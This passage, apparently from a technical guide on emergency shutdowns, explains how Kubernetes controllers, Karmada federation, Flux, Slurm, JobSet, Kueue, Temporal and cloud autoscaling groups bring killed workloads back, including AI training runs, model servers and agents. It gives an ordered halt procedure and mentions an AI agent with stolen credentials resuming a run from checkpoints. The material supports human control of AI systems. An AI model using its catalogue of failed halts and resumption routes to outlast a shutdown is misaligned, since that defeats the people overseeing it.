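| Letting a ClusterTaintPolicy add that taint | Off |
| Keeping old copies until the new ones are healthy | On, but only matters during an eviction |
| Passing on a job's identity so that it can resume from saved data | Off |

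These are the defaults in the documentation for versions 1.14 to 1.17. CNCF's announcement of version 1.19, the current release, lists priority-based scheduling as newly on by default but mentions no change to failover. On a hub with default settings, workloads from a lost cluster therefore don't reappear elsewhere. A company that chose Karmada for disaster recovery has probably turned these functions on, so a responder needs to check the hub's configuration. Karmada's *Cluster Taint Management* names the settings to look for.

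Once an eviction begins, Karmada processes one workload every two seconds by default, so 600 workloads take 20 minutes. In the policy's default "Gracefully" mode, Karmada keeps the old copies until the new ones are healthy or ten minutes have passed. In "Directly" mode it removes the old copies first, which suits programs that must never run twice at once, according to Karmada's *Cluster Failover*.

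In "Directly" mode, if the hub can't reach the old cluster, Karmada must either wait or risk running two copies, as with a StatefulSet on an unreachable node.

A job that moves to another cluster doesn't have to start over. CNCF's *Karmada v1.15 Released* (2025) describes an experimental feature for programs such as Flink, which processes data streams. Karmada copies the job's identifier into the new cluster, where another tool uses it to find the saved data and point the new job to it.

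Karmada can also move a single unhealthy workload while the rest of its cluster is working. In an example from an older version of Karmada's *Application Failover*, a two-replica Deployment can run in any one of three clusters at a time, and it moves after being unhealthy for 120 seconds. To trigger the move, the tester taints every node in the current cluster and evicts the pods. A responder who clears a suspicious workload off its nodes this way could send it to another cluster two minutes later. The example sets the mode to "Never", which leaves the original Deployment in place, so the first two pods could start again as soon as someone removed the taints.

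### Illustration: 12 replicas over three clusters

Suppose the engineer's Deployment now has 12 replicas, split equally across clusters A, B and C. Staff have turned on failover and written a rule that adds the NoExecute taint as soon as a cluster becomes unhealthy. Then the hub loses contact with C.

The hub responds the same way whether C has lost power or only its connection. After about 30 to 40 seconds it marks C unhealthy, and the rule adds the taint. Karmada then removes C from the placement and reassigns its four replicas, two each to A and B because their weights are equal. The pods already in A and B stay where they are. The web server starts in five seconds, so the whole move takes about a minute.

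| Moment | Assigned by the hub (A + B + C) | Running if C lost power | Running if C lost only its connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 12 | 12 |
| C marked unhealthy | 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 | 8 | 12 |
| After failover | 6 + 6 + 0 = 12 | 12 | 16 |
| C back in contact | 6 + 6 + 0 = 12 | Up to 16, then 12 | 16, then 12 |

If C lost only its connection to the hub, 16 copies run, although the hub has assigned 12. C's own data store still contains a Deployment with four replicas, and C's ReplicaSet controller replaces any that die. Under graceful eviction, the hub orders the deletion of the old copies once the new pods are healthy or ten minutes have passed, but the order can't reach C until the connection returns.

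C may also start its four copies again after a power cut, because its control plane restarts with the old description. The copies then run until the hub's deletion reaches C.

A responder who tries to contain a workload by cutting clusters off from the hub can therefore increase the number of copies. Isolating one of k clusters that share N replicas equally leaves this many running, if the others have room:

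```
running = N + N / k
```

With 12 replicas, the total rises to 16 across three clusters or 18 across two. In the three-cluster case, if she then cuts off B as well, the hub moves B's six replicas to A. A now runs 12, B still runs six and C still runs four, for a total of 22.

The result is different with "Duplicated" scheduling, where Karmada moves a workload only if there are at least as many suitable new clusters as failed ones. If A, B and C are the only clusters and all three already run the workload, Karmada moves nothing, and the isolated cluster keeps running its 12 copies.

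### Deleting in a member, deleting at the hub, switching off the hub

If failover is off for the same 12 replicas, isolating C adds no copies. The responder can act in a member cluster or at the hub, and the result depends on whether C is in contact with the hub.

| Action | Copies left if all clusters are connected | Copies left if C is cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the Deployment in A | 12, after A's four come back | 12, after A's four come back |
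| Delete the Deployment in C | 12, after C's four come back | 8 until the connection returns, then 12 |
| Delete the Deployment at the hub | 0 | 4, all in C, until the connection returns |
| Switch off the hub | 12 | 12 |

Deleting a workload in a member cluster fails for the same reason as deleting a ReplicaSet under a Deployment. Karmada watches the objects it has created in member clusters and recreates any that disappear while it still assigns them there. In push mode, the deletion in C lasts only because the hub can't reach C to undo it. In pull mode, Karmada's agent inside C may still have the hub's instructions cached, so the responder should stop the agent before relying on a deletion there.

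Of these actions, only deletion at the hub can stop all 12 copies. But Karmada has a setting, PreserveResourcesOnDeletion, that leaves the members' copies running when someone deletes the description at the hub. Karmada's *CHANGELOG 1.12* explains that the setting protects workloads while a company is moving them to or from Karmada. If it is on, the hub's list is empty after the deletion, but the 12 copies remain as three separate Deployments, each with its own controllers. The responder then has to delete the Deployment in each cluster, and these deletions hold because the hub no longer assigns the workload anywhere.

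She may also consider removing C from the federation, which normally deletes the workloads that Karmada placed there. According to Karmada's *Configure Controllers*, the hub uses one namespace, a named section of its records, to hold everything it has sent to a member cluster, and deletes that namespace when staff unregister the cluster. This cleanup also needs a working connection to C.

Switching off the hub does not stop pods in any member cluster. Each member's control plane still replaces killed pods and lost nodes, whereas switching off a single cluster's control plane stops replacement there. Switching off the hub does stop failover, and in push mode it also stops Karmada from undoing local changes. A responder with access to every member could switch off the hub and delete the Deployment in A, B and C, which would leave no copies running. But Karmada's control plane has its own etcd,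 which still specifies 12 replicas, so the hub sends the Deployment back to all three clusters when it starts again. Restoring a backup of that etcd could also bring the Deployment back.

If a member cluster is lost instead, the hub still has the full description of the workload and can run copies on any suitable remaining cluster, including one that joined after the incident began. Destroying a member cluster permanently removes the copies inside it, but the hub's target stays at 12 copies.

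### Clusters that share only a Git repository

Many companies run workloads in several clusters without a federation hub. Thoughtworks (2025), a consultancy, notes that many teams deploy across clusters with Flux or Argo CD and their own scripts. If each of the three clusters runs its own Flux and reads the same file with four replicas, 12 copies of the workload run, just as under Karmada. But no program maintains that total, so when C fails, A and B don't replace its four copies, and eight are left.

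The total can still recover because of load. If each copy was running at its autoscaler's target load and a traffic router sends C's users to A and B, the autoscalers in A and B each raise their cluster's count from four to six, and 12 copies run again. If the responder cut C off on purpose, she might mistake this for failover and search for a hub that doesn't exist.

Without a hub, an administrator has to halt the workload in each cluster separately or change the shared file in the repository. The change reaches only the clusters that can read the repository, and it removes the running copies only where pruning is on. In a cluster that has lost contact with the repository, Flux keeps applying the last version it fetched.

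The change may also reach the clusters one at a time. *Reliable Deployments for Large Kubernetes Fleet*, by Crespo Gravalos, an engineer at the internet company Fastly, describes a system built on Argo CD for releasing software to many clusters. A release moves to the next stage only if its health checks pass. This keeps a bad release from reaching every cluster, but if a responder removes a workload through such a pipeline, the later clusters keep running it until the earlier stages pass. A check that expects the workload to answer requests would fail as soon as the first cluster stopped it, and the removal could go no further.

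## Why do AI training runs, model servers and agents resume after being killed?

The same controllers that restart a web server also restart AI workloads, many of which save their progress. A restarted training run loads its last saved state and continues from there, and an agent can resume a half-finished task. Killing such a workload may undo only a few minutes of work, because its developers expected to lose machines often.

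### Checkpoints

Training a large language model adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, over many thousands of small steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of what the run needs to continue from a particular step. At Meta, it contains the weights, the state of the optimizer (the program that works out each adjustment) and the run's position in the training data, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026).

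Meta's system writes a checkpoint to permanent storage every 100 steps. A step takes about 20 seconds, so checkpoints are about 33 minutes apart, and killing the run at a random moment loses about 17 minutes of training on average.

The training program writes the checkpoints itself and looks for the latest one when it starts. The orchestrator usually has no part in either step. If the developers left out the checkpointing code, Kubernetes still restarts the program, but training begins again from the first step.

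*MoFa* (2025), a paper on predicting training performance, notes that a single failed GPU can stop an entire run, because the GPUs work in lockstep. Recovery usually goes like this:

1. A monitor detects the fault from an error message, a failed health check or a drop in network traffic.
2. The remaining training processes stop.
3. The system removes the faulty machine and brings in a spare.
4. The processes reconnect to each other, and each loads its part of the checkpoint.
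5. The run repeats any steps it had completed since that checkpoint, then continues.

ByteDance has automated this sequence in a system called ByteRobust (Wan, Liu and colleagues, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, 2025). Its controller runs outside the training job and keeps spare machines ready. ByteRobust can also save a checkpoint after every step, with less than 0.9% overhead, by keeping copies in the training machines' memory and on their disks.

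If a responder kills a training run's processes under a system such as ByteRobust, the diagnostic tests find no fault because the machines are healthy. ByteRobust is designed to treat an unexplained failure as temporary and restart the run. If the run fails again, ByteRobust treats a recent code change as the cause, reverts it and restarts the run again.

The restarted run may also use different code from the run the operator killed. ByteDance's ByteRobust lets engineers defer non-urgent code changes until the next interruption, then applies them during recovery.

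### How often training runs stop

In 2024, Meta reported on the training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) counts 466 interruptions in 54 days, or one every 2.8 hours. Of these, 419 were unexpected, and Meta traced about 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. More recent figures include runs on up to about 100,000 GPUs:

| Training run | GPUs | Interruptions | Share of time spent on useful training |
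|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | 16,384 | 466 in 54 days | Over 90% |
| ByteDance (2025) | 9,600 | Not given for this run | Up to 97% |
| Meta, recurring job (2026) | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 95% to 97% |
| Meta, restarting every GPU (2026) | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 44% |
| Meta, restarting only the affected part (2026) | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 80% |

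People also stop runs on purpose. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data on ByteDance's training platform, which made up 17% of all incidents. A colleague who finds a stopped run at such a company may well assume somebody forgot to restart it.

At 100,000 GPUs, a full restart takes Meta up to ten minutes. Finding replacement hardware can take five of those minutes if the job first releases all its machines. Reconnecting the GPUs takes about 200 seconds, compared with 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs. These times depend heavily on the software. *FFTrainer* (2025) cites a case in which connecting only 2,048 GPUs took 1,000 seconds.

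To avoid full restarts, Meta divided the run into 10 to 20 replicas, each with thousands of GPUs and a complete copy of the model. If one replica fails, the others continue. The failed replica restarts, copies the current state from a healthy one, contributes zero to the shared adjustment for that step, and then trains normally. This shortened the stall from ten minutes to three in an experiment with 98,000 GPUs, although Salpekar and colleagues could run only one experiment of that size.

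With this design, killing one of 20 replicas slows the run by about 5% until the replica returns. A responder has to stop all 20 to force the run back to its last stored checkpoint.

In reinforcement learning, rollout workers have the model attempt tasks while a separate trainer updates its weights from the results. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system, RobustRL, in which unaffected rollout workers continue while the trainer recovers. If the tasks involve browsing the web or running commands, the model would keep doing so after the trainer was killed.

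### Illustration: killing a training run again and again

Repeated kills can stop a training run from making progress even though it keeps restarting. Suppose a responder kills the whole run each time it has trained for a time T. The run saves a checkpoint every I seconds and takes R seconds to recover. Compared with an undisturbed run, its rate of progress is:

```
progress = floor(T / I) × I / (T + R)
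```

The floor function rounds down, because any work since the last checkpoint is lost. The table uses Meta's 20-second steps and a ten-minute recovery.

| Time from resumption to the next kill | Checkpoint every 100 steps | Checkpoint every step |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 0% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 48% | 86% |
| 2 hours | 77% | 92% |

In the top row, the run with checkpoints every 100 steps repeats the same half-hour of training indefinitely. It still occupies every GPU, and if the kills stop, it reaches its next checkpoint 33 minutes after resuming. With a checkpoint after every step, the same kills slow the run by only a quarter. The column for every-step checkpoints assumes that enough machines survive each kill to preserve the checkpoint copies in their memory or on their disks.

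Faster recovery makes killing a training run even less effective. *PHOENIX* (2026) combines simulated failures with recovery times measured on a 64-node run. Its method resumed training in about 30 seconds, while an ordinary restart took 150 seconds plus the time to repeat lost work. One simulated failure came 2,366 steps after the last checkpoint, so an ordinary restart would have to repeat about 82 minutes of training.

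### Requeueing and restart limits

On a Slurm cluster, a training run is a batch job. If one of its machines fails, Slurm by default puts the job back in the queue and later runs its script again from the beginning. The script starts the training program, which finds the latest checkpoint and continues from it.

Cancelling a Slurm job normally removes it permanently, but another job may be queued to continue its work. The team that trained the Salamandra language models had to submit a new job by hand after every error. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) recommends reducing this work with job dependencies, which start one job when another ends. The "afterany" dependency type treats a cancelled job as ended, so cancelling the current job lets the next one start. A responder has to cancel the whole chain, starting with the jobs that are still waiting.

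The word "hold" is also misleading. According to Slurm's *scontrol*, holding a running job doesn't suspend or cancel it, and the hold takes effect only if the job returns to the queue. In HTCondor, another batch system, a hold kills the running job and keeps it in the queue until someone releases it, according to *condor_hold*.

On Kubernetes, a large run often uses JobSet, an add-on that manages several Jobs as a unit. If the user has specified a failure policy and one Job fails, JobSet by default recreates them all, up to a limit the user sets, according to JobSet's *Failure Policy*. Without a failure policy, JobSet marks the whole set as failed.

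Users can exempt some kinds of failure from the restart limit. One JobSet example, meant for machine maintenance, allows no restarts after an ordinary failure but unlimited restarts after an eviction. With these settings, killing the leader (the process that coordinates the others) once ends the run, but draining the leader's node evicts the leader and restarts the run every time.

Other tools add their own restart rules:

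| Tool | What it does after a failure | Default limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kubeflow Trainer | Runs the training as a JobSet, whose rules apply | Depends on the JobSet |
| Ray Train | Restarts its workers from the latest checkpoint | No restarts, but authors can allow any number |
| Elastic PyTorch (torchrun) | Restarts the training processes, with fewer machines if the author allows it | No restarts |
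| Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, with auto-resume on | Replaces the faulty machine and resumes from the last checkpoint | Depends on the setup |

When staff combine these tools, the number of attempts multiplies. If torchrun allows three restarts and the JobSet around it also allows three, the run gets 4 × 4 = 16 attempts, assuming the Jobs in between allow no retries.

JobSet restarts workloads quickly. Its developers measured a recovery rate of 290 pods a second on a 15,000-node cluster, which would place one pod on every node in less than a minute. JobSet can also restart containers inside their existing pods. DaoCloud's *Kubernetes x JobSet*, a vendor's account, reports that this cut a restart from 2 minutes 10 seconds to 10 seconds.

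### Model servers that restart as a group

A model server loads a trained model and answers requests. The largest models don't fit on one machine, so several pods on different nodes each hold a part. LeaderWorkerSet, another Kubernetes add-on, manages these pods as a group and can run several identical groups.

If one pod in a group fails, the others can't answer requests without it. LeaderWorkerSet therefore deletes and recreates the whole group by default, according to its *Failure Handling and Restart Policies*. In an example with two groups of four pods, a responder who kills one pod takes down all four in its group, but the other group keeps answering requests and the first soon returns.

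The delay depends mainly on how long the weights take to load. If the pods of a group load their parts in parallel:

```
loading time = size of weights / (number of pods × read speed per pod)
```

If an 800-gigabyte model is split evenly across a group of four pods, each pod must load 200 gigabytes. This takes 200 seconds from remote storage at 1 gigabyte per second, or 40 seconds from a disk in the same machine at 5 gigabytes per second. If the responder kills each group after it has served for a minute, and loading is the only delay, the group is up 23% of the time with remote storage and 60% with the local disk. Powering off the machine instead of killing the pod usually forces the slower load, because the replacement machine has no local copy.

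LeaderWorkerSet sets no limit on group restarts unless the author adds one. If a group uses up its limit, LeaderWorkerSet stops its pods and doesn't recreate them until someone marks the old leader pod for recovery. Raising the limit afterwards or deleting the old pods doesn't bring the group back. Such a group stays down more reliably than most killed workloads. However, the limit applies to each group separately, and a new version of the pod template starts a new count.

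### Agents, task queues and replayed histories

An AI agent consists of a language model and a harness, the program that gives the model its task, runs the commands it writes and returns the results. The commands usually run in a sandbox, a short-lived container or virtual machine with restricted access to other systems. The model typically runs on a separate model server. If a responder kills the sandbox, the harness can request a new one. If she kills the model server, the harness may keep retrying its requests until the server returns.

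Companies that run many agents often store the agents' tasks in a queue. A worker takes a task, starts a sandbox and deletes the task from the queue only after finishing it. Amazon's Simple Queue Service hides a taken task from other workers for 30 seconds by default, and a worker on a long task has to keep extending that time. If the worker dies, the task becomes visible again when the time runs out, and another worker takes it.

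Suppose a queue holds 1,000 ten-minute tasks, and 100 workers each handle one at a time. After half an hour, 300 are done. If a responder kills every worker and sandbox at that point, 700 tasks remain, including the 100 that were in progress. If a Deployment manages the workers, it replaces them within seconds, and the new workers start on those tasks. An autoscaler that tracks queue length may also add workers, because the kills keep the queue from getting shorter.

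Some queues set a task aside after a certain number of failed attempts, usually in a second queue where staff can inspect it and move it back with one command.

A task that restarts this way begins again from the beginning unless the harness has saved its progress. Durable-execution systems such as Temporal, an open-source platform, do this by recording every completed step. Say an agent has to search some documents, write a program, test it and email the results, and its worker dies during the test:

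1. Temporal's server stops hearing from the worker and offers the task to another.
2. The new worker runs the harness's code from the start, but takes the results of the search and the writing from the recorded history, without calling the model again.
3. When it reaches the test, which has no recorded result, it runs the test and continues to the email.

If a worker dies after sending an email but before recording that it did so, the next worker may send it again. Killing agents can therefore cause them to repeat actions in the outside world, unless their developers have guarded against duplicates.

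To stop the task, a responder has to terminate it on Temporal's server. The server keeps the task's history for a period that staff choose, during which someone can restart the task from an earlier step.

### Holding a queue with Kueue

A queue manager can restart a killed workload, but it is also a convenient place to stop one. Kueue, a Kubernetes add-on, creates a Workload object for each Job, as Kueue's *Workload* explains, and admits the Job only when the team has enough of its processor or GPU quota free. If a more important job needs that quota, Kueue can evict the first one and requeue it.

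Staff submit jobs to a LocalQueue, which typically belongs to one team. Each LocalQueue feeds a ClusterQueue, which manages a share of the cluster's resources. Both have a stop setting:

| Setting | Running jobs | Waiting and new jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continue | Start when there is room |
| Hold | Run to completion | Stay in the queue |
| HoldAndDrain | Kueue evicts them | Stay in the queue |

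"Hold" is a poor choice in an emergency because it lets a training run finish, which may take weeks. The run also keeps its admission, so its own controllers still replace any pods that die. "HoldAndDrain" also stops the running pods, and Kueue's *Troubleshooting delete ClusterQueue* recommends it before deleting a queue. The command `kueuectl stop clusterqueue` has the same effect.

Eviction normally gives a program time to shut down, and some programs use that time to save another checkpoint. An evicted run can then lose less work than a killed one when it resumes.

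A responder can also stop a single job by setting "active" to false on its Workload object. Kueue then evicts the job and won't admit it again until someone changes the setting back. Job authors can also set a maximum running time, after which Kueue deactivates the job. But a colleague who submits the same job again creates a new Workload object, which is active by default.

Holding a queue also has limits. A user with the right permissions can move a waiting job to a queue that isn't on hold. With Kueue's default settings, a Job that names no queue skips Kueue altogether. A deployment tool can undo the hold if the queue's configuration in Git sets the hold to "None". When staff lift the hold, every job still in the queue can start as soon as there is room, so the responder has to remove the dangerous ones first.

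### Instances, tasks and saved state

To halt an AI workload, a responder may have to deal with up to three things: the running instances, the stored task that causes new ones to start, and the saved state from which someone could resume the work.

| Workload | Running instances | Stored task | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Trainers and rollout workers | Slurm jobs and their successors, or a JobSet and its Workload object | Checkpoints in storage and on the training machines |
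| Model server | Groups of server pods | LeaderWorkerSet or Deployment | Model weights |
| Agent | Harness, sandbox and the model's current requests | Message in a queue or unfinished Temporal task | Conversation, files and recorded history |

Stopping the instances and dealing with the stored task is enough to halt the workload, because a checkpoint can't start a program. Staff will usually want to keep the checkpoints, which may hold months of training progress and may be needed as evidence.

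Dealing with saved state becomes urgent if the responder can't trust everyone with access to it, whether a person or an AI agent with stolen credentials. Anyone who can read a checkpoint and get enough GPUs can resume the run under a new name, in a cluster the responder has never heard of. Running the model takes less because it requires only the weights, not the optimizer's state, which takes up six times as much GPU memory as the weights, according to Wan and colleagues. The responder can revoke access to the storage without destroying anything, but that won't affect copies already made.

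## In what order must a halt be carried out?

A responder can halt a workload by setting its Deployment to zero replicas or deleting it. This works only while the controllers are running, because they remove the pods. She can also stop the controllers so that killed pods are not replaced, but the remaining pods keep running, and deleting the Deployment no longer removes them.

Using the controllers is usually better, since one command can remove hundreds of pods from as many nodes. The weakness is that another program may rewrite the Deployment a moment later. The safest order leaves the workload's own controllers running and first disables whatever could undo their work:

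1. Pause the upstream writers, such as Flux, Argo CD and deployment pipelines.
2. Delete or suspend the autoscalers.
3. Block new instances.
4. Set the workload to zero or delete its top owner.
5. Remove leftover instances.
6. Deal with the machines and with other clusters.

### What returns if a step is missing

The order follows from the upstream rule: before changing an object, the responder disables the programs that write to it.

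| Step left out | What happens |
|---|---|
| Pausing writers | The deployment tool or a pipeline restores the Deployment, the autoscaler or both |
| Suspending autoscalers | A reduced number of replicas goes back up, and some autoscalers also undo a zero |
| Blocking new instances | A writer that nobody knew about starts new copies |
| Setting to zero or deleting | The running pods stay, and killed ones return once somebody lifts the block |
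| Removing leftovers | Pods without an owner, static pods and detached machines keep running |
| Machines and other clusters | Copies elsewhere keep running, and empty machines keep costing money |

The responder should suspend writers such as Flux before she deletes autoscalers. If a Horizontal Pod Autoscaler is defined in Git and she deletes it while Flux is active, Flux creates it again. Suspending Flux doesn't interrupt a pass that has already started, so she should wait for that pass to finish before deleting the autoscaler.

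A colleague can also undo the halt by reapplying the Deployment's file. If the file specifies three replicas, Kubernetes replaces the responder's zero with three. Rolling the Deployment back to an earlier version is less dangerous because it restores only the pod template and doesn't change the number of replicas.

An operator can undo a manual scale-down. GitLab's *Don't override Deployment replica counts of zero* proposes a fix for this in the operator that runs GitLab, a platform for storing and building code. Staff scaled components to zero for backups, and the operator restored the old replica count when it next reconciled. Pausing an operator prevents this, but it can also block a deletion, for reasons covered below under finalizers. If a custom resource such as the WebApp sits above the Deployment, it's usually better to leave the operator running and delete the custom resource.

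Shutting down the machines comes near the end of a halt because Cluster Autoscaler or Karpenter would order new ones if a Deployment still existed. The kubelets on the old machines are also needed to confirm that the programs have ended.

If a federation hub manages the workload, the top owner is at the hub, so step 4 includes deleting it there. Step 6 covers clusters that the hub couldn't reach or never managed.

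The responder can scale a dangerous program to zero before she looks for writers, then do so again at step 4. Flux may undo the first scaling on its next pass, but by then the program could have been stopped for ten minutes.

### Blocking new instances

Blocking new pods removes most of the need to choose between using the controllers and stopping them, because they can still delete pods but the API server rejects every replacement they try to create. While the block lasts, even killing pods one by one works.

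The simplest block is a quota, which limits what a namespace may contain. The responder should create a new quota of zero pods instead of editing an existing quota, because Flux may reset the existing one from Git. Kubernetes enforces all the quotas in a namespace, so the strictest one applies.

Quotas apply only to new objects. In one Kubernetes example, a namespace with a limit of two pods already contains three. The three pods keep running, but the API server refuses a fourth, and the Deployment's status shows a "ReplicaFailure" condition with the reason "FailedCreate".

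An admission policy is more precise. The API server applies it to incoming requests and can refuse pods by label, image or account across the whole cluster. The responder should limit the policy to pod creation, because a rule that also refuses updates can interfere with deletion, which sometimes requires a final update to the object.

Neither kind of block stops the kubelet from restarting containers in existing pods or from starting static pods, which it does without going through the API server. A zero quota also prevents harmless new pods from being created in the same namespace, including any that an operator needs for its cleanup.

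Once the quota blocking new pods is removed, a surviving Deployment starts its pods again, though perhaps not immediately. The ReplicaSet controller retries after each refusal, at intervals that grow to about 17 minutes. Seeing no new pods for ten minutes after the quota is removed is therefore weak evidence that no Deployment survived.

### Autoscalers and the meaning of zero

If the Horizontal Pod Autoscaler's minimum is above zero, manually setting a workload's replica count to zero suspends the autoscaler until someone raises the count by hand, according to the Kubernetes documentation.

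Since version 1.37, though, a replica count of zero can mean either that staff halted the workload or that an autoscaler reduced it to zero and will bring it back when work arrives. The feature is on by default, but staff have to set the autoscaler's minimum to zero to use it. The autoscaler also needs a measurement that is available when no pods are running, such as the length of a queue. In the documentation's example, the autoscaler runs between zero and ten queue workers, one for every 30 waiting tasks.

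When the autoscaler removes the last replica, it records a condition named "ScaledToZero". If the condition is true, the autoscaler keeps reading the queue and will start the workers again. If a person set the replica count to zero, the condition isn't true and the workload stays paused.

A responder may find a Deployment of AI agent workers already at zero because their queue is empty. No instance is running, but the workload has not halted. Setting the number to zero again changes nothing, so the autoscaler's status condition presumably stays true, and the next batch of tasks starts the workers again. The responder can check the condition with `kubectl describe hpa`, but deleting the autoscaler is safer.

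KEDA, an add-on commonly used for queue workers, checks its queues every 30 seconds by default and can restart a workload even if a person scaled it to zero. It has a separate pause setting to prevent this.

Scaling a Deployment to zero sometimes lasts longer than deleting it. The Kubernetes documentation recommends leaving the replica count out of the manifest when an autoscaler manages it. If Flux then reapplies the manifest, a Deployment that a responder scaled to zero stays at zero, because the manifest sets no count. If the responder deleted the Deployment instead, Flux recreates it with the default of one replica, and the autoscaler then adjusts the count.

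### Controls inside the cluster

Several Kubernetes settings have names that promise more than they do. The table also includes CronJobs, which create a Job on a schedule.

| Control | Effect | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Zero replicas | Removes all pods of a Deployment or StatefulSet | A file, operator or add-on can restore the number |
| Paused Deployment | Stops the rollout of a changed pod template | The ReplicaSet controller still replaces killed pods |
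| Suspended Job | Ends the Job's running pods and creates no more | Resuming it restarts the unfinished work |
| Suspended CronJob | Creates no new Jobs | Jobs that have started continue, and a missed run may start as soon as someone resumes the schedule |
| DaemonSet with a placement rule that no node meets | Removes its pods from every node | There is no replica count to set to zero, and an upstream writer can restore the old rule |
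| Quota of zero pods | Refuses new pods in one namespace | Running pods stay |
| Admission policy | Refuses new pods that match a rule | Running pods stay, and static pods bypass it |
| Deleted namespace | Removes everything in it and refuses new objects meanwhile | Harmless workloads go too, and a deployment tool can create the namespace again |
| Argo CD with automatic synchronisation off | Stops automatic changes from Git | Anyone with permission can still synchronise by hand |
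| Suspended Flux Kustomization | Stops changes from Git and the correction of differences | A pass in progress finishes, and Git may contain a setting that ends the suspension |

For queued AI jobs, the queue holds described earlier belong in the same toolbox.

Pausing a Deployment is probably the easiest of these controls to misunderstand. The pause is meant to let staff make several changes to a template and release them together. Existing pods keep running, and Kubernetes still replaces any that stop. If a responder swaps the program in the template for a harmless one, the change has no effect while the pause lasts. She can still scale the paused Deployment to zero.

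Breaking the template on purpose doesn't work well either. In another example from the documentation, somebody misspells the name of the program's image, the package of files that a container starts from. The Deployment controller creates one new pod, which can't start, and keeps all three old ones, because a rolling update, the default, keeps at least 75% of the desired pods available. With the alternative, "Recreate", Kubernetes ends the old pods first, so the same mistake would leave no web server running.

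### Zero in a cloud instance group

Step 6 needs similar care, because cloud groups separate the replacement of machines from their removal.

AWS's *Suspend and resume Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling processes* lists nine processes in an Auto Scaling group that staff can suspend individually. Suspending "Launch" keeps new machines from starting but leaves the current ones running, and the group still terminates unhealthy machines. When Launch resumes, the group immediately replaces all the machines it terminated, according to AWS's *How suspended processes affect other processes*, so the responder has to change the group's size before resuming Launch.

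An operator who suspends every process in an Auto Scaling group also suspends "Terminate", so the group can't remove machines when it scales in. If she suspends Terminate alone, the group may even grow to as much as 10% above its maximum size, because its rebalancing process can start machines in one zone without ending those in another.

AWS's *DeleteAutoScalingGroup* says to empty a group by setting its minimum size and desired capacity to zero. Deleting the group also sets its maximum size to zero, according to AWS's *Delete your Auto Scaling infrastructure*. Deleting a group that still has running machines requires the "force" option, which works even while Terminate is suspended, according to AWS's *Considerations for suspending processes*. Deletion also destroys the logs and disks on the machines. A responder who wants to examine a machine can detach it from the group first, but then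 she has to stop it herself.

On Google Cloud, the responder turns off the group's autoscaler and then sets the target size to zero. Google Cloud's *Managing autoscalers* warns that a change to an autoscaler may take a couple of minutes to show, so she should confirm that it is off before resizing the group. The mode "only scale out" would be a bad choice, because in a single-zone group the autoscaler would still override any manual size below its own recommendation, and in a regional group staff can't set the size by hand at all.

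Google Cloud's *Turn off repairs in a MIG* describes how to stop a managed instance group (MIG) from recreating failed machines. Turning off repairs does not remove any machines. "Abandoning" a machine takes it out of the group but leaves it running, according to Google Cloud's *Add and remove VMs from a MIG*.

Microsoft's *Autoscale best practices* explains that if staff manually set the number of machines in an Azure scale set outside the configured minimum and maximum, autoscale moves it back to the nearer limit. With a minimum of two, a scale set that staff reduce to zero returns to two machines. Microsoft's *Overview of autoscale with Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets* shows how to switch to manual scaling and set the number there. Microsoft also notes that staff can suspend automatic repairs separately.

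When staff delete a single machine from a scale set in "flexible" mode with the ordinary command for virtual machines, Azure's autoscale can also take up to several hours to register the change, according to Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Azure Monitor autoscale*. A few hours without a replacement are therefore weak evidence that the halt has worked. Autoscale never restarts a stopped machine, according to Microsoft's *FAQ for Azure Virtual Machine Scale Sets*, but it does create new ones when it needs capacity.

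| Cloud | To stop replacement | To remove the machines | Setting to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Suspend Launch | Set minimum and desired capacity to zero, or delete the group | Suspending Terminate |
| Google Cloud | Turn off the autoscaler and repairs | Set the target size to zero | "Only scale out" |
| Azure | Switch to manual scaling and suspend repairs | Set the instance count to zero | A zero while autoscale has a higher minimum |

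### What delays removal

Even after the right command, a program can keep running for seconds, hours or indefinitely.

A pod's grace period is 30 seconds by default, but the pod's author can change it, and a training run may have an hour to save a checkpoint. A responder can cut this to one second with `kubectl delete pod --grace-period=1` and still have the kubelet confirm that the pod has stopped. A grace period of zero requires force deletion, which does not wait for that confirmation.

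Scaling a StatefulSet to zero removes its pods one at a time by default, starting with the highest number, so their grace periods add up. If 20 database pods each use their full 30-second grace period, the shutdown takes ten minutes. Deleting the StatefulSet removes them all together in about half a minute, but a database that depends on an orderly shutdown may lose data.

Cloud groups have a similar delay. Google Cloud may wait for open connections to finish and then take up to 60 seconds more to remove a machine. Some groups also let their machines shut down gracefully, but the command for deleting particular machines has an option to skip the graceful shutdown.

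A finalizer is a mark on an object that delays its deletion until a particular program has finished some cleanup. When the responder deletes such an object, the API server only writes a deletion time into it, and the object remains until the program removes its mark.

A finalizer on a pod delays only the removal of the pod's record, because the kubelet stops the containers anyway, but a finalizer on an owner can keep the whole workload running. Suppose the WebApp has a finalizer that the operator is supposed to remove, and the responder stops the operator before deleting the WebApp in the default background mode. The WebApp stays in the store, so the garbage collector still finds an owner for the Deployment and doesn't delete it. The web servers keep running until the operator is running again or someone removes the finalizer by hand.

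Removing the finalizer by hand skips the cleanup, so any rented virtual machine or access key that the operator would have deleted remains in place. The responder should therefore leave a trustworthy operator running until the deletion is complete. If she doesn't trust the operator, she has to stop it, delete the Deployment herself, and then search for anything else the operator created.

A PodDisruptionBudget limits how many of a workload's pods can be evicted at once during maintenance. If the budget requires all three web server pods to be available, `kubectl drain` can't evict any of them and keeps retrying. The budget applies only to evictions, so it doesn't block deleting a pod or its Deployment, or scaling to zero. A responder who clears nodes with `kubectl drain` may conclude that the workload can't be removed, even though deleting its Deployment would remove it right away.

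No control plane setting can stop a program on a disconnected node. Someone has to access the machine directly or have the cloud provider terminate it.

### Illustration: one service in both directions

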